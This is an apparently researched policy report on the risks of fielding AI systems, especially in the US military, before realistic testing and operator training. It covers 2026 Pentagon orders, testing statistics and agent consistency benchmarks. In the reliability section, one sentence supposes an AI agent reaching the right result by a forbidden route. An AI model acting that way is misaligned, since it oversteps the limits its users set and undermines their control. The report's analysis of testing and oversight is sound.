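# Fielding AI systems without prior testing: reliability and operator-training risks

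## What rapid fielding is and which checks it skips

Rapid fielding means putting a system into real use on a schedule that shortens or skips the usual testing and training. Armed forces do this when a war or an arms race seems to leave no time, and companies do it when a competitor is close to releasing a rival product. With an AI system, this may mean that nobody has measured how often it fails in the conditions it will meet or taught its operators where it tends to fail. Hurried buyers of tanks and aircraft have long run the same risks, but the risks are greater with AI because a machine-learning system learns its behaviour from data. Engineers cannot predict from its design what it will do with an unfamiliar input, so they have to rely more on testing.

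That testing concerns two properties. Reliability is the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. Fitness for use is broader and means that the system does what its actual users need in the conditions they face. A translation program might translate 99 of 100 sentences correctly and still be unfit for a checkpoint because it takes half a minute to answer.

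A system is rapidly fielded when people begin to depend on it in operations before it has had a realistic trial, however long it took to develop. An army that spends ten years on a system and then sends it to the front without such a trial has fielded it rapidly, while a team that writes software in three weeks and then tests it for six months has not. Prototypes and experiments are a separate case, because the people involved expect failures and nothing important depends on the result. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) treats a weapon as fielded once a unit has it for real missions, as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments, even if the purchasing office still calls it a prototype.

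Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, where the Pentagon publishes many of its rules and congressional auditors publish their findings.

### The ordinary path to the field

Suppose an army wants software that marks enemy armoured vehicles in drone video. Under the ordinary American process, the software would have to pass four kinds of checks.

Developmental testing comes first. The maker and the office buying the software check it against its specification. For example, they might test whether it finds nine vehicles in ten on a prepared set of recordings, and what it does when the video link drops. The aim is to find engineering faults while they are still cheap to fix. Its weakness is that the test conditions come from the specification, and the people at the controls know the system well.

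In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use the same software at night and in dust, against an opponent who uses decoys. Testers check whether the mission goes better with the system than without it. Software that meets its full specification can still fail because its alerts arrive too late or are so frequent that the crew stops looking at them. The services' own test agencies run these trials. A separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees them so that the people who promised a delivery date don't judge the results. Federal law bars a major weapons program from moving past low-rate production until this testing is complete.

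The next check is operator training. Directive 3000.09 requires the military services to certify that operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have learned what the system can do and how to use it with proper judgment. The services must also keep reviewing whether operators and commanders understand its limits in realistic conditions. In the example, a crew would learn that the software mistakes burnt-out hulks for working tanks. Instructors can teach this only if testers have found it, so without operational testing, the training course will lack much of what it should cover.

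The last check is permission to field, which involves several approvals. Security officials authorize the system to operate on military networks, safety officials review the hazards, and lawyers review any weapon. For certain autonomous weapons, meaning those that can select and attack targets without further human action, the directive adds a senior review. Before fielding, three officials (the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff) must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, that adequate training exists, and that a monitoring regime is in place. They must also see a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour found later. A review of this kind catches gaps in the documentation but finds few new faults in the machine.

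### The faster routes

Congress created the best-known shortcut, the middle tier of acquisition, in 2015. One of its two branches takes a prototype to a working capability within five years. The other buys proven technology, with production to start within six months. The Pentagon calls this second branch "rapid fielding", a narrower use of the term than the one here. Military Times reports that the middle tier bypasses traditional acquisition steps and has roughly 110 active efforts.

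Middle-tier programs still conduct tests, but they can lose outside review because the operational test office's formal mandate does not cover the pathway. Staff of that office told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, that the services could use the middle tier to avoid certain operational and live-fire tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports this concern but gives no documented case of such avoidance.

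A second route serves urgent operational needs. A commander reports a gap that threatens lives or the mission, and the Pentagon tries to fill it within two years, often much sooner. Testers check only what the schedule allows, mainly safety and basic performance. Once the system is in use, officials decide whether to drop it, keep it or turn it into a regular program.

A waiver leaves the schedule as it is and lifts one requirement for one system. Under Directive 3000.09, any of four senior officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense for a waiver in cases of urgent military need. This waiver covers only the senior review. The duty to carry out developmental and operational testing is in another section of the directive, which applies whatever the acquisition pathway, and the waiver clause does not mention that section. So a weapon with a waiver should still go through its tests. But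 three senior officials no longer have to confirm that the tests took place, and for a program in a hurry that requirement may be the main reason the tests happen at all. The clause sets no expiry date. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver under the directive.

### The orders of 2026

These routes were built as exceptions, but in 2026 the Pentagon's leadership made speed the general rule for AI. Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, in a memorandum on January 9. He considers delay a greater risk than imperfect systems.

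In the most concrete provision, Hegseth told the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to arrange deliveries from AI vendors so that the latest models can be in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. Test results apply to the version tested. If a vendor releases a new model every couple of months, a unit may receive the next one before anyone has learned how the last one behaves. The provision also applies the same deadline whatever the stakes. The projects in the same memorandum range from GenAI.mil, which gives three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models, to a network of AI agents for battle management, whose work ranges from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Thirty days may be ample for a tool that drafts routine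 emails, but it is very little for the battle-management agents.

In the memorandum, Hegseth also says he wants to eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, authorizations to operate, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" implies that testing itself inhibits fielding, although the grammar also allows a milder reading in which he wants to remove obstacles to testing. To deal with such obstacles, he ordered a monthly Barrier Removal Board, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, that can waive any requirement not set by statute.

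The AI office must track how fast systems deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, and future funding will depend mainly on usage and mission impact. Hegseth ordered no matching measure of how often the systems are wrong. He did call for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators receive AI tools and give feedback within days. This erodes the distinction between experiment and fielding, because a tool that a unit uses on a real mission is in operational use even if the program calls it an experiment.

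President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It also calls for frontier models to reach national security staff "without delay", but its testing requirements are firmer. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is reliable and controllable, and must put testing, evaluation, validation and verification in place. The memorandum defines reliability as a system's ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. This is close to the engineering definition but leaves out probability, so an agency can affirm that a system is reliable without stating a number.

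NSPM-11 also required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Within 120 days, by October 3, officials had to submit standardized test methods for national security AI and to develop and implement a training curriculum on what AI systems can and cannot do. The same deadline applied to new procurement rules for bringing in the most advanced models quickly. A planned test range for national security AI depends on funding from Congress. The 30-day target for new models dates from January, almost nine months before the common methods for testing such models were due.

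Two September memoranda applied the approach to particular fields. Hegseth signed one on the 28th to speed up the use of counter-drone systems, some of which rely on AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, approvers will issue interim or time-limited permissions when testing points to low or manageable risk, and a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders can also use test results that another service has already accepted. This is the most careful of the fast routes of 2026, since it assumes that tests exist and tries to prevent duplicate ones. It also treats a delivery as a failure if the operators lack the training to use the system lawfully and safely. Reusing results is dangerous because a drone detector's success at a desert base is weak evidence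 of how it will perform beside a busy airport, and someone has to judge whether the two count as the same use. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a replacement version of the memorandum on November 10.

The other memorandum, dated September 30, created Project Agincourt, a plan for a future military command devoted to autonomous warfare. A small Pentagon office for unmanned systems will try a purchasing process built on rapid testing and fielding. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. If the task force takes on all three jobs, the people who evaluate a system will work alongside those ordered to deploy it, which independent operational testing exists to prevent.

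### Fewer people to do the checking

A check can also lapse because too few people are left to perform it. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days, according to a Military Times report on GAO's June 2026 findings. The number of posts had risen back to 45 by September 2025. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years at 237 or more. As of February 2026, the list included 15 of the roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, although Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen its oversight of that pathway.

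The shorter list did not offset the loss of staff. Before the cut, the office had about two programs for every authorized civilian post. Afterward, with 45 posts and 173 programs, it had nearly four. This comparison is rough because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military personnel. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled emerging technologies.

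The figures cover weapons of every kind, and GAO did not separate out those that use AI. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. GAO found a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not identify any weapon that had done so. That is weak reassurance, because fewer overseers would also find fewer such weapons.

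The Pentagon's other relevant staff work on "responsible AI", its programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy enough that soldiers will adopt them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, counts 378 reported uses of AI across the department and 64 lines of effort in a 2022 plan for carrying out the programme. A division of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office promotes this work through assessment, testing and monitoring. The Pentagon had authorized ten posts for the division in 2023. Three were filled as of February 2026, and GAO judged the department unlikely to fill the rest, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

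GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects. Most had taken at least first steps toward the responsible-AI principles, but four said their project's requirements did not align with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, covering ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the Pentagon to carry out outstanding AI recommendations from GAO's earlier reports.

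The AI office's place in the hierarchy creates another problem, which more hiring would not solve. Its chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary until August 2025, when the office moved under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Five months later, Hegseth told the Under Secretary to set up the Barrier Removal Board. Under Directive 3000.09, the AI office also issues the guidance on how to test AI in weapons. The same chain of command therefore writes the test guidance, speeds up deployments and considers requests for waivers.

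### The duties that remain

The board cannot override statute, so the strength of each remaining duty depends on its source. The requirement for operational testing of major weapons programs is the strongest, because Congress wrote it into law. That requirement covers the largest and slowest purchases, but much AI software never becomes a major program. GAO has asked lawmakers to consider whether the test office's legal mandate should explicitly include the middle tier.

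Directive 3000.09, a department policy, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to go through realistic developmental and operational tests, including a search for unexpected behaviour. It also requires further testing after software changes to show that critical safety features still work. A weapon that received a new AI model every month would therefore need a new round of tests every month. On a plain reading, the board could waive these requirements, because they are non-statutory and Hegseth's memorandum does not exempt the directive from the board's waiver power. NSPM-11 is a stronger barrier to a blanket exemption, because a Secretary's board cannot set aside a President's instruction to test. But that instruction is general and leaves open how much testing is enough.

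The directive also leaves out cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and autonomous systems that are not weapons. The senior review has further exemptions for semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks that leave little time to respond. The directive covers software that ranks possible targets for an analyst if it forms part of a weapon system, but arguably not if it runs on a separate computer and passes its list along. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the whole AI-assisted kill chain as a weapon system, and notes that the present definition would have to change first.

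NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by early September and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the duties described here are those in the January 2023 text. If the department changes the directive, it must tell the congressional defense committees within 30 days. The Senate may go further. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported that one of its panels approved such rules in the summer, but they will not be binding unless both chambers pass the bill and it becomes law.

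Weapons must also still pass a legal review. Before the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, lawyers must examine whether it is consistent with domestic law and the law of war. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires many states to conduct such reviews, but the United States never ratified it and conducts them under its own directives. The September counter-drone memorandum keeps the reviews and asks lawyers to answer within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Ten days may be enough to read a file, but the larger problem is that the file may lack test results. A lawyer who must judge whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians needs measurements of how often it confuses them.

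At least one recent rule keeps checks in place. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reported that since September 8, 2026, Pentagon software teams have had to treat AI-written code as unverified input and give it much the same review and security testing as code written by hand. A person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical or security-critical function.

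### Commercial releases and the European exception

Companies that build general-purpose AI models answer to no operational test office, and most of their testing before a release is voluntary. Competition affects how much they do. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. Testers had about six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one recalled that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient. That is possible for a set of known questions, which a machine can run in an hour when people once needed weeks, but less plausible for faults that nobody has yet thought to ask about. In the same month, OpenAI revised its safety framework to include what is in effect a waiver, reserving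 the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

These shortened tests also matter to the Pentagon, because a military user who receives a model within 30 days of its release depends heavily on whatever testing the vendor has already done. The vendor did that testing for a public product.

The European Union's AI Act has a tighter emergency exception, though it applies only to civilian uses such as policing and disaster response because the Act excludes military and national security systems. High-risk systems must normally pass a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before they enter service. Article 46 allows a national authority to let a specific system into use early for exceptional reasons, including public security and the protection of life and health. The permission is temporary, and the assessment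 must go ahead in the meantime. In an emergency, police or civil protection services may start using a system before they apply for permission, provided they apply without undue delay. If the authority refuses, they must stop using the system immediately and discard everything it produced.

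## How much evidence shows that an AI system is reliable

A test can settle a claim that a system is reliable only if the claim contains a number. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure for a stated time or number of uses, under stated conditions. For example, a complete claim about the software that marks armoured vehicles in drone video might be that it has a 99% chance of missing no vehicles during a two-hour daylight flight over open country. Nobody can check the claim if it leaves out the length of the flight or the daylight.

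Reliability differs from accuracy, which is the share of correct outputs on a particular set of test cases. Software that marks 99% of the vehicles in a test set will still miss at least one on most flights if there are a hundred vehicles along each route. Robustness is how well performance holds up when inputs or surroundings change, for example when dust covers the lens. Safety concerns the harm that failures cause. A detector that freezes once a month is less reliable than one that marks an ambulance as a tank once a year, but it may well be safer.

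The engineering definition suits AI agents less well. An agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that the definition needs a clear notion of failure, a known mix of tasks and a fixed set of conditions. But an agent may reach the right result by a forbidden route, its users give it whatever tasks come up, and the websites and databases it works with keep changing. There is therefore no definite probability to measure for everything an agent might do, though testers can avoid much of this problem by limiting their claim to one kind of task.

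### Trials without a failure

The simplest reliability test runs a system n times and passes it only if it never fails. Suppose the system succeeds with probability R on each trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result gives no clue to the next. The chance of n successes in a row is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. A system worse than R has an even smaller chance. If the tester chooses n so that Rⁿ is no more than 5%, a system that falls short of R will pass at most one time in 20, and a clean run gives 95% confidence that the system reaches R. For any level of confidence C, the relation is C = 1 − Rⁿ. Solving for n gives

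n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is a standard formula, and Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), used it to work out how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves.

Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least 0.90 reliable takes 29 trials without a failure. Showing 0.99 takes 299, and 0.999 takes 2,995. Each additional nine requires about ten times as many trials.

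Reversing the same calculation gives the rule of three. After n trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. If a vendor reports 60 flights without a failure, the software may still fail on as many as one flight in 20.

The 95% means that a substandard system would fail the test at least 95% of the time, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a vendor patches the software after each failure without improving it, then starts the test over, a substandard system has up to a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

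A good system can also easily fail the test. Software that fails on average once in 200 flights has half the failure rate that a 0.99 requirement allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. Testers can allow for this by permitting one failure, but they then need 473 trials instead of 299 to show 0.99 reliability. The shortest test is therefore the one a decent system is most likely to fail, and officials with a deadline may be tempted to explain the failure away.

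### Why repeated trials count for less

All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent and reflect the conditions of real use. Testers in a hurry are likely to rerun old scenarios, because that is quicker than staging new ones, and the repeated trials are then not independent. Suppose they fly 10 scenarios 30 times each, for 300 trials. If the software handles a convoy on an open road at noon well, it will probably do so on all 30 flights, so the flights after the first few add little evidence.

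Statisticians describe this with a correlation within groups. It is 0 if two trials of the same scenario are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if they always come out the same. To find how many independent trials the results are worth, they divide the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, and the 300 trials are worth about 44. If none of them failed, the tester can say that the failure rate is below about 7%, where 300 independent trials would have supported 1%. (The correction was made for averages, so it is only approximate for a run without failures.)

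Flying the same scenarios more often would hardly help. At that correlation, 10 scenarios provide at most as much evidence as 50 independent trials, however often the testers repeat them. New scenarios help much more, and testers with 299 flights would learn the most by flying a different scenario each time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents, tracing how uncertainty carries over from repeated attempts to tasks and from tasks to scenarios.

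### Long tasks

An agent that plans a supply convoy might take 50 steps, such as looking up a road, checking a fuel figure and drafting an order. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one error spoils the plan, the chance of a sound plan is 0.99 to the 50th power, or about 61%. For the plan to succeed 95% of the time, each step can fail only about once in 1,000 attempts.

Testing a task's steps separately takes almost as many step trials as testing the whole task. For a 50-step task, showing that the whole task succeeds 95% of the time takes 59 runs without a failure, or 2,950 steps. Showing the matching success rate for a single step takes about 2,900 trials. Testing whole runs is better because it also exposes faults in how the steps fit together.

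The steps in a real task are rarely independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, which makes 61% too pessimistic, or it may build on the mistake. Because these effects work in opposite directions, a per-step score is a poor guide to how often the whole task will succeed. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) note in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that each output in a chain becomes the next input, which changes what repeated trials mean. They count repeatable behaviour among eight assumptions of ordinary testing that agents weaken.

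### Where testing runs out

Showing that a system is very reliable takes an impractical number of trials. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software that is allowed only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait to 114 years, but a single failure would still give a very poor estimate of the failure rate.

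Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also considered running the tests faster than real time. This helps if the system receives inputs rarely. If software receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing could show that it meets the same standard. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing at that speed saves no time. Testers must also judge whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

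*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), published the same year, reached a similar result with a different argument. If software has run for t hours without failing, and the observer knows nothing else about it, it has a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion hours without a failure must therefore first watch the software run for a billion hours without one.

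Littlewood and Strigini then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. A developer's record helps a little. If all five of a company's earlier projects met their target, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that the sixth will do so is six in seven, which is far too low for an airliner. Mathematical proofs apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining different kinds of evidence gives only modestly more confidence than any one kind alone. Fixing a fault can also introduce a new one of unknown size, so the only way to be sure of the repaired version is to run it for a long time as well.

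Kalra and Paddock, writing for the research organization RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are safe. American drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. This would take a hundred cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are some 70 times as common as deaths, so the 95% confidence test for injuries would take only a few million miles.

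These results mean that testing alone cannot show that a system is as reliable as its makers hope, even if it is. But not every system needs to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civilian ones, because advanced technology also protects its users from the enemy. They added that where people perform a task badly, as in some kinds of surgery, even a moderately dependable machine can reduce the risk. For many military uses of AI, a reliability of 0.99 or 0.999 may be enough, and testers can demonstrate that with sufficient effort. Even though they cannot prove a rate of one failure in a billion, it is still worth running 299 trials, which would show with 95% confidence, if none failed, that the system fails less than once in a hundred.

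### What has been answered since

In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible through simulation. Such tests are still open to doubt because the simulator may be inaccurate, and so may the test oracle, the independent standard a tester uses to tell right outputs from wrong ones. A billion simulated miles provide little evidence about a hazard that nobody put into the simulation. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected readers who thought they had set a fixed limit on the reliability that can be demonstrated, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the evidence about it and the money available for testing.

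Littlewood and Strigini also disagreed with engineers who cited the 1993 paper to defend certifying software without quantifying its reliability. The two researchers argued that if the evidence is too weak to show that a system meets a requirement, the options are to field it with limited confidence, hold it back, or temporarily accept a lower requirement. That is a political decision about acceptable risk and should be openly treated as one.

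A second line of work concerns how much weight evidence from before the test can carry. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) developed a cautious way to include such evidence. Assessors state only a belief they can defend, such as 90% confidence that a car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever one gives the least favourable result. With that starting belief, their formula cuts the 275 million miles to about 69 million.

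The reduction in test miles depends almost entirely on how confident the assessor is at the start. An assessor who begins with 50% confidence in the same claim needs about 273 million miles, almost as many as one who begins with none. Prior evidence therefore helps mainly when it gives assessors good grounds to be nearly convinced. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such grounds could come from a simple safety mechanism, such as one that stops the car. Engineers can verify this mechanism by conventional methods because it involves no machine learning. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high initial confidence could reduce the test miles to a feasible number. A program that has skipped developmental testing will have trouble justifying 90% initial confidence.

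Waymo's taxis had covered 170.7 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2025 and reached 200 million in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Injuries proved measurable, as Kalra and Paddock had predicted. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 7.1 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury than human drivers would have had. For deaths, 200 million miles was still short of the 275 million needed, even assuming no one had died. Waymo gathered this evidence while carrying passengers in a few cities, so it couldn't have informed the decision to release the cars.

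### How much AI agents vary from run to run

Unlike ordinary software, AI agents often give different answers to the same input in the same state. Two agents that each complete 80% of their tasks can therefore differ in how predictably they fail. If one always succeeds at the same four-fifths of its tasks and always fails at the rest, an instructor can warn operators which tasks not to give it. If the other has an 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task, it will complete a given task five times in a row only 33% of the time, and nobody can predict which attempt will fail.

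Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured the reliability of 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. One has 165 questions that require web searches and work with files. The other has 26 airline customer-service requests, which remained after 24 of the original 50 were found to contain errors. Where a model allowed it, they switched off the random sampling that varies its wording. Answers still varied because of effects such as rounding and server load.

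Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of the five runs that succeeded. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. The agent's outcome consistency is its average score over all tasks. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists values from 0.55 to 0.87 for the 15 agents. These figures correct those in an early version of the study, whose formula scored every task with mixed results as zero.

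Consistency rose more slowly than accuracy. On the airline tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was right 60.3% of the time and had an outcome consistency of 0.80, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Four months later, its successor, GPT-5.5, reached 79.5% accuracy and 0.83 consistency, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. A score of 0.83 means that on roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in some runs and failed in others.

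Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid progress brought only small gains in reliability, which they score by combining consistency, robustness and how well an agent can predict its own failures. The score deliberately leaves out how often the agent succeeds. An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent, and the least accurate agent on the tracker, at 17%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, the same as GPT-5.2 achieved on the airline tasks. By the engineering definition, a rise from 60% to nearly 80% success is a large gain in reliability. Their finding is better read as a warning that the remaining failures have not become much easier to anticipate. It is based on two benchmarks, each with one way of setting up the agents.

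Other measurements show the same variation. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent built on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro made three attempts at each of 107 planning and optimization tasks. It solved 47 of them at least once but only 14 all three times. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) had agents examine identical financial data three times and give a yes-or-no conclusion each time. Two runs disagreed 12%, 15% or 20% of the time, depending on the model. Newer models also have this problem on hard tasks. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to rebuild electronic circuits from experiments on their pins. GPT-6 Astra passed 5 of the 18 tasks on both of its attempts, or 7 when it was given guidance about what the circuit did. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 6 on both attempts, with or without the guidance.

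There is also evidence that better models can be much more consistent. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran a weaker and a stronger model three times each on cases that required finding the cause of a fault. Agents using the weaker model solved 32–36% of cases on some runs but not others, compared with 7–8% for the stronger model. The share of cases solved at least once rose by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so the stronger model did better mainly because it nearly always solved the cases that the weaker one solved only sometimes.

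An average score can hide inconsistency between repeated attempts at the same task. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole set of tests three times for two models, and their overall success rates typically moved by about one percentage point, because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out over many tasks. A buyer who sees nearly the same average three times may conclude that the agent is steady, even though an operator who makes the same request three times may see it succeed on some attempts and fail on others.

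Princeton's figures for GPT-5.5's accuracy and consistency on the airline tasks imply a correlation of roughly 0.7 between runs of the same task, well above the 0.2 in the drone example. At 0.7, 300 trials in 10 groups of 30 would provide only as much information as about 14 independent trials. The estimate rests on only 26 tasks, and the correlation could differ for a system that seldom fails. Still, the estimate suggests that a tester learns much more from a new task than from another run of an old one, even when the agent's answers vary.

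### What a few days of testing can rule out

Suppose a unit has five days to test the drone software and can stage 60 flights a day, each in a different scenario. That makes 300 trials. The table gives the chance of seeing at least one failure in 30, 300 or 3,000 trials.

| True failure rate | 30 trials | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |
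| 1 in 1,000 | 3% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |

Half a day of flying would almost certainly expose software that fails one time in ten, and five days would probably expose software that fails one time in a hundred. The least reliable systems are the quickest to find, which is a strong argument for a short test even in an emergency. But if the software fails one time in 1,000, the unit has about a 75% chance of seeing no failures in five days.

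Whether a rare failure matters depends on how often people will use the software. A unit that flies 20 missions a month would see a one-in-1,000 failure about once every four years. An army that flies 10,000 missions a month would see it about ten times a month, even though it most likely never appeared in the test.

Rare conditions are harder to cover. If fog affects 2% of real flights, a representative set of 300 will include about six in fog. Even if all six go well, the software could still fail on as many as 39% of foggy flights. Testers can stage extra flights in fog if they know fog is a problem, but in a few days they have little time to discover which conditions are difficult. Running the software overnight on thousands of recorded clips doesn't solve this if the clips come from a dozen flights, because clips from the same flight are strongly correlated.

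Test results also go out of date quickly. If the vendor supplies a new model every month, five days of testing would take up a sixth of each model's time in use. Zhao and colleagues worked out how to carry some confidence over from an old version to a new one, but the assessor must first justify a belief about how the two failure rates are related. If the vendor has retrained the model and the unit doesn't know what changed, the unit has little basis for that belief.

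## Why a good test score does not show fitness for use

If the drone software completes 299 varied flights without a failure, the unit knows that it rarely fails at the task the testers set, but that may not be the task the unit needs done. Suppose the specification requires software that marks tanks, and the software marks every tank in view, including those already burnt out. It is reliable and meets its specification, but an artillery unit that needs to know which tanks can still fight would waste shells on destroyed ones.

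A specification records what someone expected users to need, often years before anyone used the system. A system that reliably meets its specification is fit for use only if it also helps its users do their job in the conditions they face. The same software can therefore be fit for one unit and unfit for another.

American military testers judge fitness for use in two parts. Operational effectiveness is how well ordinary troops can accomplish their mission with the system, in the environment and against the enemy they expect. Operational suitability is how well they can use the system and keep it working, which includes whether it is reliable, safe and compatible with their other equipment, and whether its demands on training, maintenance and crew are manageable. A detector that finds every tank but needs an engineer beside it all day may be effective but not suitable.

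Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone video with computer vision, ran into this problem at its first site, in Somalia in 2017. The software analyzed each frame separately, so the marks around objects flickered on and off. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book on the project, told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the software also marked far too much and that the analysts soon stopped using it. A tester who scored the software on still images would not have noticed the flicker.

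A poor score does not prove that a system is useless, either. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong. Yet during a live raid, the software spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Software with that error rate could help analysts notice things they had missed, as long as they checked its detections, but relying on it for a strike without such checks would have been dangerous.

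Sometimes a test score measures something less important to the user than it seems. In an Air Force exercise in 2025, human staff took about 16 minutes to write three plans for striking a set of targets, while AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* reported that not all of the AI's plans would have worked. If an officer needed five minutes to check each one, checking all ten would take 50 minutes, about three times as long as the staff spent writing theirs. The useful measure would be how long it takes to give the commander a plan that works.

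### The operating envelope

An operating envelope is the stated set of tasks, conditions and inputs for which there is evidence that a system works. For the drone software, it might be marking uncamouflaged tanks in daylight, over open ground without snow, using a particular camera within a particular range of heights. The envelope is useful only if a crew can recognize the conditions it lists. "Scenes similar to the training data" would not help them, because they have never seen the training data.

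Some Air Force leaders want to limit AI to a narrow range of uses. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey, a leader of the service's battle-network programs, favoured uses in which operators have a good intuition of what the results should look like. They can then catch many of the errors themselves. But people need AI most for tasks that are too large or too fast for them to check this way.

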